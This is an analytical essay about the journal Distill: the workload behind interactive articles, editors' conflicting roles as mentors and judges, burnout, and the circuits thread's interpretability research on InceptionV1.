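Distill's editors defended these editor articles in 2021. They argued that few people were both interested in this kind of work and able to do it, so the same people ended up writing and editing. Sometimes Distill invited an existing author to become an editor. Editors who mentored authors closely were also offered co-authorship. The editors wrote that each editor article took immense effort and tried something new in scientific publishing, and they suspected that there were many silent but happy readers for every critic.

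The small pool of authors is a convincing explanation for the high proportion, and it fits the decline as more outsiders began to contribute. Readers' satisfaction is less relevant, because the critics were asking whether the journal had applied the same standard to everyone. The quality of an editor's article doesn't show whether the process was fair.

Distill's editors reported that the journal had avoided publishing several of their own articles that they thought would be valuable to readers, because such articles could look like "a kind of corruption". They did not name the articles or say how many there were. If they were right about the quality, they held their own work to a stricter standard than other people's, and readers missed out on good explanations.

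## What an interactive article takes to make

Distill's pool of authors was small partly because few researchers could make the kind of interactive article it published. An interactive article is a scholarly article published as a web page, with diagrams that respond to the reader. At the top of Goh's article on momentum, for example, a reader can change the step size and the amount of momentum and see how the path towards the solution changes. Conlen's doctoral thesis, *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles* (2021), defines the term more broadly as narrative text combined with interactive graphics and computational simulations, which also covers a good deal of journalism.

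A blog post can contain the same diagrams as an interactive journal article, but its author needs nobody's approval to publish it. A PDF with supplementary code also lets readers experiment, if they are willing to download the code, install its dependencies and get it running. A computational notebook removes most of that setup because the code runs from a web page, but readers still have to understand the code to do much with it. An interactive article lets people who can't program experiment immediately, but only with the settings its author chose in advance.

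Some Distill articles combined these formats by putting the code behind a diagram in a notebook. Distill's editors called this "active reproducibility", meaning that repeating someone's work should be convenient as well as technically possible. Distill never required interactivity, and Greydanus pointed out that some strong Distill articles had no fancy diagrams or demos.

### From a text file to a published article

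An author started with one file in HTML, the language of web pages. The smallest example in Distill's guide, *How to Create a Distill Article*, has six lines. One of them loads the Distill template, the open-source web code that gives an article its layout, citations and footnotes. The author could open the file in a browser and see a page in Distill's style without setting up a web server.

The template relies on web components, which are tags that programmers add to HTML. To make a footnote, an author put its text in a `dt-fn` tag. The template numbered the note and displayed it when a reader hovered over the number. For citations, the author pasted references into the file in BibTeX, a format many computer scientists already use, and marked each citation in the text with a `dt-cite` tag. The template replaced the tag with a number, showed the reference's details on hover and compiled the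 bibliography. Later versions of the template have slightly different tags. Hay Lab's *a distill-style blog post*, a sample page from a Caltech laboratory, uses `d-footnote` instead of the older guide's `dt-fn`.

Distill chose numbered citations because longer citations make a densely referenced text hard to read, and readers could hover over a citation to see its details. It still encouraged authors to name researchers whose work they discussed at length, since those researchers would like people to associate them with their work.

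The diagrams were the difficult part, since the rest was not much harder than preparing a conventional paper. Distill recommended ordinary drawing programs such as Illustrator and Inkscape for static diagrams. For moving ones it recommended D3, a library for JavaScript, the programming language that web browsers run. An author could also combine the two by drawing a complicated picture by hand, labelling the parts that should move and writing code only for those. But the template didn't help an author decide what a diagram should let readers change, write the simulation behind it, or make it respond quickly enough to be pleasant to use.

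Each article had its own repository on GitHub, a folder that keeps every saved version of its files. The simplest held an HTML file, some images and a script. Distill otherwise let authors work however they liked, and their choices varied widely. Distill's GitHub account held 55 repositories in 2024. Of the 25 most recently updated article repositories, GitHub labels twelve as mainly HTML, eight as mainly JavaScript, two as mainly notebooks, two as mainly TeX (the usual typesetting language for mathematics) and one as mainly Svelte (a newer tool for building web pages). These labels are a crude measure, since an HTML file can contain a lot of code, but at least eight of the articles involved writing a substantial amount of software.

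While the authors worked, Distill's software automatically built the current draft and put it at a password-protected address. Authors could send this address to colleagues for comments, knowing they would see the latest version. To submit the article, the authors shared the repository with Distill's reviewers and emailed the editors. On publication, Distill saved a finished copy of the page with the template's changes built in, made the repository public and moved it to the journal's account. Readers could then inspect the code behind a diagram.

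The template remained a side product of a small group. In its documentation, Distill (2018) called it "research code" and said it was not an official product of Google or any other institution that supported the journal. Authors could report bugs on GitHub, but no company had promised to fix them.

### How many hours

Three estimates of authors' time are public, and they measure different things.

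| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Distill's page for authors | Often more than 100 hours | Writing and illustrating one article, by all its authors together |
| Olah, on his blog | 50 to 200 hours | Most of the articles he wrote for the blog before Distill |
| Greydanus | About twice as long as a conference paper | From the first idea to the final draft, and again for the review |

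Distill offered its figure as a test of whether an article was suitable, which depended on whether its authors were willing to spend as long as it took. A hundred hours is two and a half weeks of full-time work, and it covers only the writing and illustration. An author with new results also had to do the research, and an author explaining old results had to understand them far better than someone who only cites them.

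The range Olah gave on colah is about what Distill told newcomers to expect, even though he was one of the most experienced people in the field at this kind of work and had no peer review to deal with. This suggests that much of the time goes into the explanation itself and that a better template could save only some of it. He also found that readers' expectations had become a burden, because he could no longer publish a thought without putting a huge amount of energy into it.

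Greydanus gave the most detailed account of how the time was spent. His article, *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, is about how a program can learn to estimate the future reward it will get from a given situation. Before writing it, he reread a standard textbook, watched a course of lectures and worked through the ideas at a whiteboard. He deleted everything and started again "a couple times". He made the diagrams in Illustrator and wrote the demos in JavaScript himself. Olah and other members of the editorial team spent a lot of time teaching him the skills he needed.

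He described all this as frustrating and sometimes painful, but recommended it to others and thought it would make them better researchers. He advised them to forget the expectations that come with a conference paper. For a conference, he imagined explaining his results to one of his professors, and for Distill, to a smart undergraduate. Many conference papers identify a weakness in earlier work and propose something better. A Distill article was more like a report in the natural sciences, in which the author observes something, analyses it and describes what they found.

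His estimate is hard to convert into hours because conference papers vary so much and he was probably thinking of calendar months as much as working time. But it may be the most useful of the three for someone early in their career. If a Distill article takes as long as two conference papers, an early-career researcher needs hiring committees to count it as two, and many committees were not sure it should count as even one.

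None of these estimates comes from a timesheet, and they leave out the editors' hours, which for some articles nearly matched the authors'. When the editors put the journal on hiatus, they said the main bottleneck was the effort these articles took and the unusual combination of scientific and design expertise they required. The editors also thought many authors had not realised what they were taking on.

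### Who did what for the momentum article

*Why Momentum Really Works* has a single author, but Goh's acknowledgments amount to a list of the skills an interactive article needs.

| Stage | Contribution | Who |
|---|---|---|
| First drafts | The mathematics, text and original diagrams | Gabriel Goh |
| First drafts | Editorial advice and encouragement | Marcos Ginestra |
| Revision | New designs for many diagrams, a consistent look and a faster page | Shan Carter |
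| Revision | Comments on everything from the structure to the alignment of equations | Chris Olah |
| Revision | The title | Michael Nielsen |
| Peer review | Criticism and the discovery of two errors | Matt Hoffman and an anonymous reviewer |
| After publication | Correction of an equation that was off by one | Osemwaro Pedro |
| After publication | Correction of spelling and grammar throughout | Dan Schmidt |

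The opening diagram also depends on contour-drawing software that three other people wrote, including Mike Bostock of the steering committee. Goh could clearly have written a good article alone, since he had made working diagrams before Carter redesigned them. But few researchers could have got a designer of Carter's ability to help for free, or had two of the journal's founders revise their draft.

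In one of the diagrams, Goh compared momentum to a weight on a spring. The weight's distance from its resting point represents the remaining error in one direction, and β, the share of the previous movement that carries over, determines how freely the weight swings. The diagram plots the weight's position and speed over 150 steps, and readers can try different values of β to see how the motion changes.

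Suppose the step size multiplied by the curvature, αλ, is 0.01. Without momentum, 99% of the error remains after each step. According to *Why Momentum Really Works*, the best value of β for this direction is

β = (1 − √(αλ))² = 0.81

and with this value only about 90% of the error remains per step in the long run. If the reader raises β to 0.99, the weight swings back and forth past its resting point and about 99.5% of the error remains per step. This much momentum is worse than none.

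A reader can discover this by trying a few values, without following the algebra. But the previous paragraph makes the same point with three numbers and took far less time to prepare. The interactive diagram adds the shape of the motion and all the values in between. Whether that is worth several days of work depends on how many readers need it and how many of them use the controls.

An article that combines mathematics, prose and working software has a lot to check, and Goh's many helpers missed at least one mistake. In a footnote, Goh gives the long-run rate for a swinging weight as 2√β, but the formulas just above it lead to √β. With β at 0.81, the printed rate would mean that the error grows by 80% at every step, when it really shrinks by 10%. The mistake doesn't affect the main argument, which uses the correct rates.

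### Finding people with the skills

*Communicating with Interactive Articles* (Hohman, Conlen and colleagues, 2020), a review published in Distill, compares making an interactive article to building a website rather than writing a blog post. Some people can do everything themselves, but many of these articles come from teams with separate writers, programmers and graphic designers. Newspapers employ such teams, but university research groups usually don't, so a student has to learn the missing skills or find a friend who has them.

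Hohman and Conlen had also run their own magazine of interactive articles, *The Parametric Press*. One of its authors, Omar Shehata, told them that he had wanted to write his article about the JPEG image format for years but had never had the opportunity, support or incentive. This is slight evidence for the belief of Distill's founders that a lack of venues was holding back good work. But the magazine gave him editorial support as well as a venue, so we can't tell from his case which of the two he had been missing.

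The work also continues after publication. Web technology changes so quickly that an interactive diagram can stop working within a few years, while a PDF from the 1990s still opens. To address this, the magazine offered a downloadable archive copy of every article, which readers could play back without the original website. Interactive diagrams also take extra work to make accessible to readers with disabilities. A blind reader can have a program read the text aloud, but someone has to design a separate alternative to a diagram that makes its point through dragging and watching.

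AI models that write code on request have probably reduced the programming work since Distill closed, especially for authors who don't know JavaScript. Distill did not count programming separately from writing and drawing, so it is unclear how much of the 100 hours this would save. An author still has to work out what a diagram should let readers discover, and notice when it misleads them. Goh's and Greydanus's accounts suggest that this took many attempts.

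### Whether readers benefit

The best argument for this effort would be that readers understand more. Hohman and colleagues drew on more than sixty interactive articles and on research in education, journalism and visualization. They identified five things the format is good for: connecting people with data, making systems playful, prompting readers to reflect, personalising what they read and reducing mental load.

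Research on learning gives some support to most of these. People learn better from words and pictures than from words alone. Students who explain material to themselves learn more, and quizzes help them remember it later. Learners also do better when a teacher divides information into segments. An interactive article can do all of this. The New York Times, for instance, has published charts in which readers draw the line they expect before they see the real one, which makes them think about why their guess was wrong.

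But these findings support particular teaching techniques, and an author could use most of them on paper, since a textbook can also have pictures, questions and short sections. The findings don't show that readers learn more by moving a slider than by looking at three well-chosen static pictures, which is what an author deciding whether to learn D3 needs to know.

Hohman and colleagues believed in interactive articles, and some of them built tools for making them, but they wrote that there was only limited empirical evaluation of whether the format works. Large publishers keep their figures private, and people may read differently in a laboratory than at home. One of the few public data points came from the New York Times, which found that only a fraction of its readers interacted with anything that wasn't static and suggested that designers move away from interactivity.

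A year later, Conlen wrote that interactive articles can improve learning by getting readers actively involved, but that authors had little guidance on designing them, partly because there was little evidence on how people use them in real situations. Hohman was more confident in an interview for Storybench's *Behind the Scenes Interviews*, claiming "a moderate boost in information retention" over reading alone. Hohman knew the research on learning well, and the claim is a plausible summary of it, but it doesn't come from an experiment on articles like Distill's.

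A fair experiment would be difficult to run. It would need two versions of the same article, one with interactive diagrams and one with the best static diagrams the same designer could make in the same time. Otherwise, the interactive version might do better because more work had gone into it. The readers would also need a reason to learn the subject, and the test would have to measure whether they could use the idea afterwards, since that was the purpose of Distill's explanations.

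By Distill's own count, 3% of readers opened the notebooks. That figure measures use rather than understanding, and it is little guide to how many readers tried the diagrams. Many more probably did, because the diagrams appeared in the middle of the text and needed no knowledge of code. The figure does show that interest falls steeply when readers have to do something more demanding.

Olah and Carter's arithmetic about research debt helps to put the effort in proportion. By August 2018 Distill had had over a million readers for twelve papers, an average of at least 83,000 per paper. If interactivity adds 100 hours of work to an article with that many readers, it saves as much time as it takes when each reader saves between four and five seconds. If only 3% of readers use the interactive parts, each of them would have to save about two and a half minutes, which is still quite possible for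 a subject as confusing as momentum.

If a paper had 200 readers and all of them used the diagrams, the diagrams would have to save each reader half an hour, and few diagrams save that much time.

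## Editors as mentors and as judges

Most researchers lacked the design skills to make an interactive article, so Distill's editors set out to help them. The editors improved authors' articles and wanted them to succeed, but also had to accept or reject those articles on behalf of readers. Editors at most journals do a lot of judging and only a little mentoring, whereas Distill's editors did so much mentoring that they found it hard to judge the articles.

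### What the mentoring cost

In August 2018 the editors reported that mentoring could take 20 to 80 hours per article. In 2021 Distill reported that some early articles had taken more than 50 hours of mentoring, spent on diagrams, writing style and the presentation of the science. The editors, all volunteers, compared this to writing a short article of their own.

If each of the twelve papers that Distill had published by August 2018 took 20 to 80 hours of help, the total was 240 to 960 hours. This is only an illustration, because not every paper needed that much help and at least seven were co-written by one of the founders, Olah or Carter. At the same rates, the other five at most would have taken 100 to 400 hours over nearly two years, or no more than about four hours a week for the whole team.

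That seems too little work for editors who described themselves as "severely over-capacity". They probably also mentored authors whose articles never came out, since Distill referred to tens of hours "per submitted article". The number of such articles is not public. The editors were also writing their own articles and had 59 prize submissions to judge. The hours probably came in bursts, too. An editor who spends 80 hours on one article over two months works nearly ten extra hours a week.

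Much of this help also came too late. Mentoring is most useful at the start of a project, but Distill's editors often saw an article only after its author had settled the basic approach. They also tried to help everyone who submitted, whereas a mentor would normally choose a few people with similar interests.

### Review before and after August 2018

After the informal early reviews, Distill's editors adopted a policy that included mentorship, and later called it "pretty radical". In August 2018 they removed the mentorship policy and began to consider only complete submissions, judging them as submitted. By default, articles already submitted stayed under the old policy.

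Under the new policy, an editor led both the initial check and the peer review, and chose outside reviewers for the expertise the article needed. Distill's stated times for these two stages add up to between five weeks and four months, though it warned that they depended heavily on how quickly authors responded. Greydanus estimated that review took twice as long as at a conference. Large machine-learning conferences usually take three or four months to reach a decision, so his estimate suggests a longer wait, probably six to eight months.

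Reviewers assessed each article with a worksheet, the final version of which has eleven questions scored from 1 to 5. One is about the significance of the contribution, five are about communication and five are about scientific integrity. A better explanation counts as a research contribution in its own right. The communication questions cover structure, writing, diagrams and how readable the article is given the difficulty of its topic. Under integrity, reviewers consider whether the article is frank about its limitations and how easily someone could replicate or falsify the results.

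The worksheet made the standard clearer, but it has no pass mark and no question about whether Distill should publish the article. If an article scored 5 for its science and 2 for its diagrams, the editor still had to decide whether to reject it, ask for changes or help fix the diagrams.

### The public review logs

The public reviews are in GitHub issues, which are discussion pages attached to an article's repository. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / distillpub/post--multimodal issues and pull requests* lists the entries for a 2021 article about multimodal neurons, which are units in a neural network that respond to the same idea in different forms, such as a photograph and a written word. The first five entries are the formal review: three reviews, a response from the authors and an editorial decision. All five came from a shared account, so the list does not identify the reviewers.

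The next entry is about references missing from the finished page, and it is the only one in the log marked as closed. Readers then opened nine more, all of which were still open more than three years later. Most of these correct typing errors, but one is about a figure that does not match the text. Someone may have fixed the errors without updating the log, but review after publication only works if somebody deals with what readers find, and Distill had only volunteers to do that.

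The log for Goh's momentum article dates from when Distill still promised mentorship. It goes back to early drafts, so readers can see how the ideas developed and how Goh and his reviewers discussed them. Outside review helped here, since the anonymous reviewer found two errors in an article that Olah and Carter had already worked on closely.

Andreas Madsen's *Visualizing memorization in RNNs* came out in March 2019, seven months after the reform, and lists its three reviewers. Madsen (2019) compared how three kinds of recurrent network complete a half-typed word. Two of them were almost equally accurate, at 52.0% and 51.4%, but his diagrams suggested that the more accurate one made much better use of earlier words in the sentence. He warned that his observations might not hold for other data or settings, a kind of limitation the worksheet covers.

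Madsen wrote that feedback from the Distill team and the reviewers had "dramatically improved" the article. A small discrepancy remained between the main text, where all three networks have two layers, and the appendix, where one of them has a single layer with an extra memory inside it.

### Why the roles conflicted

The editors attribute the conflict first to loyalty, because an editor who works closely with an author becomes the article's champion. The editor also ends up judging their own advice, for instance when deciding whether a diagram they told the author to redraw is now good enough. Teachers face the same problem when they mark the work of students they have taught, and many universities bring in an outside examiner for a doctoral thesis because they don't want to rely on the supervisor's judgement.

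An editor's help could also amount to co-authorship, and authors sometimes offered it. The editors thought this would create healthy incentives, because it would reward an editor for tens of hours of work that readers never saw. But it was not always clear when editing became authorship. Carter, for example, redesigned Goh's diagrams but did not become an author.

An editor who became a co-author could no longer judge the article. Even if an acting editor took over, the journal would be publishing another article by one of its own editors, which critics already complained about. Editors therefore had to choose between doing unrewarded work and accepting co-authorship that might damage the journal's reputation.

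Rejection was painful for both author and editor. The author might have followed the editor's advice for months, and the editor would have nothing to show for the time. Editors must have been tempted to ask for another round of changes instead. They called the combination of mentoring and judging "paralyzing", and acknowledged in 2018 that some authors had experienced a "slow and indecisive review process".

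Other publishers combine the two roles with less trouble. At a university press, an editor may encourage an author for years and argue for the book, but outside readers report on the manuscript and a board of academics usually has the final say. The editor can keep supporting the author even if the board turns the book down. A magazine editor may commission an article, rewrite half of it and then drop it. The magazine often pays the writer a reduced "kill fee", and readers don't treat its decision as a judgment of whether the science is sound.

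Journals with paid editors are a closer comparison. The Nature Reviews journals, for example, employ full-time editors who commission articles, edit them closely and, with advice from outside reviewers, decide whether to publish them. These editors are also both mentors and judges, but they have a salary and working hours for the job, so they don't need co-authorship as a reward. Editors can therefore do both jobs, but it was much harder for Distill's few volunteers, particularly when they wanted their decisions to carry academic weight.

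It also matters whether editors accept a paper before or after they help to improve it. Frankel's *Rethinking Gatekeeping in Science* describes a system that the journal eLife introduced in 2023. Its editors decide whether to publish a paper before they send it to reviewers. The journal then aims to publish the paper with its reviews, whatever the reviewers think, and the authors decide when to stop revising. By the time anyone suggests improvements, the authors no longer have to worry about rejection. Distill could have accepted promising drafts and then mentored their authors, but some authors would have failed to reach its standard. It would then have had to publish weak articles, which would have been awkward for a journal meant to set an example.

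The Alignment Journal, a newer journal for research on making AI systems do what people intend, divides the work among more people. According to *The Alignment Journal: Organization, Personnel and Scope*, it has eight senior editors with authority over scholarly decisions, who usually recruit another editor to lead each review under their supervision. A software lead and a head of operations support the team. Distill had two editors at its launch and three in August 2018, so it would have had to recruit to divide the work this way.

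In some fields it is also easier to help an author without losing one's judgement. Smith, who was editor-in-chief of the Journal of Open Source Software, argues in *The Evolving Role of Scientific Editing* that the journal's collaborative, open reviews change the editor's role as much as the reviewer's. The journal's reviewers work through a checklist of fairly concrete items, such as whether the software has a licence and documentation. A reviewer can help an author add missing documentation and then check that it is there. Distill's reviewers had to judge whether an explanation was outstanding, which is much more a matter of taste.

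Kent Anderson's advice to add a layer of management seems more sensible given that the editors both mentored authors and judged their papers. A manager could have chased late reviews and told authors when the editors had done enough for them.

### Burnout and the authors' experience

Several of Distill's volunteers burned out. In 2021 the editors blamed this partly on their conflicting goals. They wanted to mentor people but had to reject them, and they wanted to write beautiful articles for a journal that was supposed to be independent of them. They also blamed standards they could not sustain, which left them with "a constant sense that we were falling short". They had never settled how much they owed an author who submitted an article.

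The editors thought that burnout among multiple volunteers pointed to a problem with the journal's structure. That is reasonable, but the volunteers also had demanding jobs and perfectionism in common, as they admitted when they explained why the prize was late. They might have burned out at a simpler journal too. Still, the editors' explanation fits their 2018 update, which described the excessive hours and dual roles three years before they had to explain the closure.

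The authors who described the process in public were mostly positive. Greydanus found the editors demanding but sincere about involving new people, and called his experience good overall. Madsen thanked the Distill team for its patience and feedback. But both had an article published, and Greydanus later helped draft the closing notice. Authors who gave up or were rejected had less reason to write about the process.

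The editors were more critical of their own work than these authors were. They had hoped to offer engaged, rapid review, but by 2021 they thought it had become much slower and more like a typical journal's. They were no longer sure that it improved articles enough to justify the time authors spent on it.

### Why the 2018 reforms were not enough

The 2018 reforms were meant to reduce mentoring, bring in more editors and eventually extend the journal to other disciplines. The editors did cut back on mentoring, but in 2021 every article still took them significant work. In January 2020, well over a year after the old policy ended, Greydanus described long hours of teaching from the editors, though his article may have started under that policy.

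Under the new policy, Distill promised authors less but expected just as much from them. Researchers still lacked design skills, and five of the worksheet's eleven scored questions were about communication. If the editors had judged articles strictly as submitted, they would probably have had to reject many promising ones, but if they helped improve them, they would again be both mentors and judges.

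Recruiting editors was also slow and laborious. Distill wanted people who shared its unusual aims and would work without pay. For a new discipline it wanted two editors, so that they could discuss difficult cases and the subject would not depend on one person. It would review an article by a candidate from outside its field, with an outside editor to assess the science, but called this kind of review "especially difficult and expensive". Recruiting therefore added to the existing editors' work before a new editor could help them.

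The wider scope was supposed to enlarge the small pool of authors and editors, but it would also have brought more articles to edit. Satyanarayan's arrival gave Distill more expertise in human-computer interaction, but the journal's page for authors still describes its field as machine learning and expansion as a long-term hope.

Meanwhile, Distill was publishing more. Excluding editorials, it added eight entries to its front page in 2017–2018 and fifteen in 2019–2020, so even if the editors had halved the time they spent on each article, their total hours would have stayed about the same. Two of the later entries were covers for threads, each with several articles.

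The reforms did not include paying anyone to edit. A paid mentor could have worked with the authors and left the volunteers to judge the articles. The highest estimate for the first twelve papers is 960 hours of work, or 24 weeks at 40 hours a week. If its donors had agreed, the $125,000 prize fund could have paid an ordinary academic salary for considerably longer than that, though Distill would still have needed to find someone with the right skills.

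## The circuits thread

In March 2020 Distill tried out the thread, a format in which authors, rather than editors, made most of the decisions about what to publish. A thread had short articles, comments and an open discussion channel on Slack. Distill described the format as a cross between "a Twitter thread, an academic workshop, and a book of collected essays". Its articles could be less finished than ordinary Distill papers, and Distill asked readers to treat them as early, exploratory research.

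Each article in a thread came out when it was ready, and outsiders could propose articles or criticism. People could also cite the thread as a whole. Its author list included every participant in alphabetical order and could grow as more people joined. A special issue of a journal also collects articles on one subject, but it usually has a guest editor, a deadline and ordinary peer review, and it is complete when it comes out. A blog series can keep growing, but it belongs to whoever runs the blog, and critics normally have to reply somewhere else. Nobody can cite any part of a single long paper until all of it is finished.

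### One network, many small findings

The circuits thread started from a familiar account of deep learning, in which the neurons in each layer combine features from the layer before into more abstract ones. Some researchers had come to doubt this account. The thread explored what would happen if a group took it seriously and tried to understand every neuron in a whole network and the connections between them. It focused on InceptionV1, which won the image classification task in a major competition in 2014 and has around 10,000 neurons, a number the contributors thought a group could manage.

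A project like this produces findings about ten or fifteen neurons at a time, which is very little for a normal machine-learning paper. The work can also grow unexpectedly. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Curve Detectors* that they had expected to need a week to understand a family of neurons that respond to curves, but spent months on it. They split their planned paper into three, on how the neurons behave, how the network builds them and how they compare across networks. In a thread, they could publish the first while still working on the second, though the third never appeared there.

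Circuits articles also need a lot of pictures. A neuron in InceptionV1 computes

max(0, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

where *b* is a constant and each *wx* is a weight multiplied by an earlier neuron's output. An earlier neuron with a positive weight excites the later one, and an earlier neuron with a negative weight inhibits it. Because a neuron covers a patch of the image, its connection to one earlier neuron is often a whole grid of weights, for instance five by five, and the pattern in the grid matters. The authors therefore drew the grids in colour.

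The thread's overview of the first five layers covers 1,056 neurons. Readers can click on a neuron to see its weights to the 50 neurons it connects to most strongly in the previous layer and the 50 in the next. This lets them look for connections that don't fit the authors' account, instead of relying on examples the authors picked.

### Tools from earlier Distill articles

The Circuits thread represented each neuron with a picture, using a method that *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) had described. A computer starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels so that a chosen neuron fires more strongly. Patterns appear in the image because they make the neuron fire, so the method shows a cause and not just a correlation. But it shows only what excites the neuron most, and the neuron may respond differently to ordinary photographs. A separate method,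 attribution, identifies what in a particular image led to the network's response.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) combined several such techniques in shared interfaces. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) tried to give an overview of whole layers. They ran images through InceptionV1, recorded how strongly the neurons fired and turned millions of these measurements into a map of features that readers could browse. Google Research announced the atlas as joint work with OpenAI and released notebooks for people who wanted to make their own.

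These articles gave researchers good ways to see what a network had detected in an image. The circuits thread also examined the network's weights, which show how it detects those things.

### The three claims

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) opened the thread on 10 March 2020. Its six authors, who all worked at OpenAI, made three claims, which they called speculative. The first was that features are the basic units of a neural network, and that each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer (often just one neuron). The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously. The third, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. The authors compared themselves to Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about biological cells in 1839.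 Two of Schwann's claims have survived, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

"Zoom In" gives its strongest evidence for simple features such as curves, which it tests in seven ways. It describes its evidence for universality as anecdotal, since only a couple of simple features had been seen to recur across several networks.

They also reported a serious difficulty with treating neurons as features. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the connection between them could represent any of 25 relationships.

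Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects only cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition. It allows a network to represent more features than it has neurons, and causes little confusion as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. But superposition is a problem for people who want to read a network's weights directly, as *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, part of a later series on language models, explains.

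In a forum discussion of *Zoom In*, one commenter asked whether Conway's Life was interpretable. Conway's Life is a grid of squares that turn on and off by a simple rule. Anyone can predict what a single square will do next, but predicting the whole grid takes a lot of computation. A network could also have parts that are easy to understand and behaviour that isn't. Olah and colleagues had acknowledged that statements about circuits are much smaller than statements about a whole network. They thought researchers could, with enough effort, break the large statements down into small ones, but none of the nine articles did this for InceptionV1 as a whole.

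### The other eight articles

The overview of early layers came next, in 2020, and sorted their neurons into families such as edge, line and colour detectors. *Curve Detectors* followed the same year and showed that ten neurons in one layer respond to curves at different angles.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, published on 8 December, found that many neurons are rotated, resized, mirrored or recoloured copies of one another, and that their weights have the same symmetry. If *a* and *b* are two connected features and *T* is a transformation such as a rotation, then approximately

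W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

The weight between two features stays about the same when both rotate together. Someone who understands one curve detector therefore understands most of what there is to know about the other nine. The researchers also trained a network in which they forced half the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was "abysmal" because they had not tuned it, but it learned curve detectors and several other families they knew from InceptionV1. They regarded this as a successful prediction, and it is better evidence than another example from the same network would have been.

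*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021), published on 27 January, describes fifteen neurons that fire when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other is smooth or blurred. The team had not expected to find them. The network mainly uses them to detect the edges of objects, which makes sense because photographs often show a sharp object against a blurred background. The team also found similar neurons in three other networks, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers.

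This was the thread's best evidence for universality, which may also extend to brains. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues wrote that finding a previously unknown feature in biology after artificial networks had predicted it would be extremely strong evidence. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. AZoLifeSciences' *Newly Discovered Neurons Respond to Complex Spatial Frequencies* (2026) describes neurons with a two-part receptive field (the area a neuron responds to), in which each part prefers a different level of detail. The resemblance is striking but not exact, because one part of the biological receptive field responds to textures and the other only to precisely arranged patterns, a difference that Schubert and colleagues did not describe in the artificial detectors.

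*Curve Circuits* came out on 30 January 2021. In InceptionV1, a curve detector receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors at a similar angle, laid out along the curve, and negative weights from those at the opposite angle. Cammarata and colleagues used this pattern and others from the network to set the weights of a new network by hand. The new neurons responded to drawn curves in roughly the same way as the originals, over a range of sizes and angles. This supports the team's account of the circuit, since it would be hard to build a working copy from a badly mistaken one, but the original also has many small weights that they did not understand.

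The last three articles moved away from individual features. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) presented techniques for drawing weights and putting them in context, and compared the task to working out what a compiled program does without its source code. *Branch Specialization*, published on 5 April 2021, is about larger structures, which it compares to organs. When a layer splits into separate branches, related neurons tend to end up in the same branch.

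Three days later, in *Weight Banding*, Petrov and colleagues (2021) described horizontal stripes in the final layer's weights that were so uniform they first took them for a bug. According to the summary in the newsletter Dynamically Typed's *#63*, the stripes occur in three networks but not in AlexNet, which lacks global average pooling, a step that discards information about where things are in the image. Petrov and colleagues suggested that the stripes preserve some information about vertical position before pooling discards it.

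### Checking a curve detector

*Curve Detectors* lets readers examine the evidence about one neuron, number 379 in layer 3b, in unusual detail. Many of the photographs that excite it most are of clocks, so it might detect clocks rather than curves. The paper investigates this by turning the terms *wx* in the neuron's formula, which give the exact contribution of each earlier neuron, into a picture of what influenced neuron 379. Readers can click on a large patchwork of photographs to replace each one with its picture, then click again to check whether the curve really is in the photograph.

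Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves at an opposing angle, without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired. When it fired strongly, the image was nearly always a curve, but it rarely fires strongly. To allow for this, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied each level of firing by how often it occurs, which gives its share of the neuron's average output. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that output.

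"Curve Detectors" suggests that much of the rest came from labelling errors and noise. Its pictures showed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated, and he had started to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves. The paper concludes that in these cases the neuron detected curves better than a person. A sceptic could object that the pictures come from the network itself, so they can't independently prove that a photograph contains a curve. Readers can best settle this by comparing the pictures with the photographs.

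A PDF could print both sets on facing pages, so the click mostly adds convenience. The article's notebooks add more, because readers who can program can use them to reproduce the figures and more easily follow up the weaker results. For example, the article reports that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could sharply alter the neuron's response. It also reports gaps in the range of angles that the ten neurons cover, though other neurons that respond to two angles help to fill them.

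*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which separate features spread over several neurons, and found more curve detectors at some of the missing angles. Its tests were modelled on those in *Curve Detectors*. The result supports the claim that features are directions, and shows that looking at single neurons had missed some of the curve detectors.

### Who reviewed the thread

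The circuits thread did not use Distill's ordinary peer review. People could suggest articles in the Slack channel, and the thread's existing authors decided whether to include them. An uninvolved editor stepped in only if the authors disagreed. Distill described the articles as invited, but two of its founders, Olah and Carter, were on the team that wrote them.

This rule meant that people were largely approving their own work when the articles came from the team, though it might have worked well for submissions from strangers. It could not apply to *Zoom In*, which had no earlier authors, and it was a much weaker safeguard than the acting editors who handled other articles by editors. Seven of the thread's nine listed authors gave OpenAI as their employer in at least one article.

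The articles received outside criticism before publication. Olah and colleagues thanked the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 about not using tuning curves, which are graphs of how a neuron's response changes as its input varies. They later used these curves in several articles. Vincent Tjeng and Daniel Filan pointed out unclear passages in a draft of the equivariance article, and *Curve Detectors* thanks nine people for detailed feedback. But the authors were free to ignore these readers, and the articles name them without publishing their comments. Madsen's ordinary Distill article, by contrast, lists its three reviewers.

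The Slack channel was open to anyone and had more than 300 members when *Curve Detectors* came out, and more than 600 by *Curve Circuits*. This is a large audience for such detailed work, though membership doesn't measure participation. Distill had also promised to publish critical commentary from experts in neighbouring fields between the articles, but none of the thread's nine entries is a commentary.

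### The 2019 discussion and the second thread

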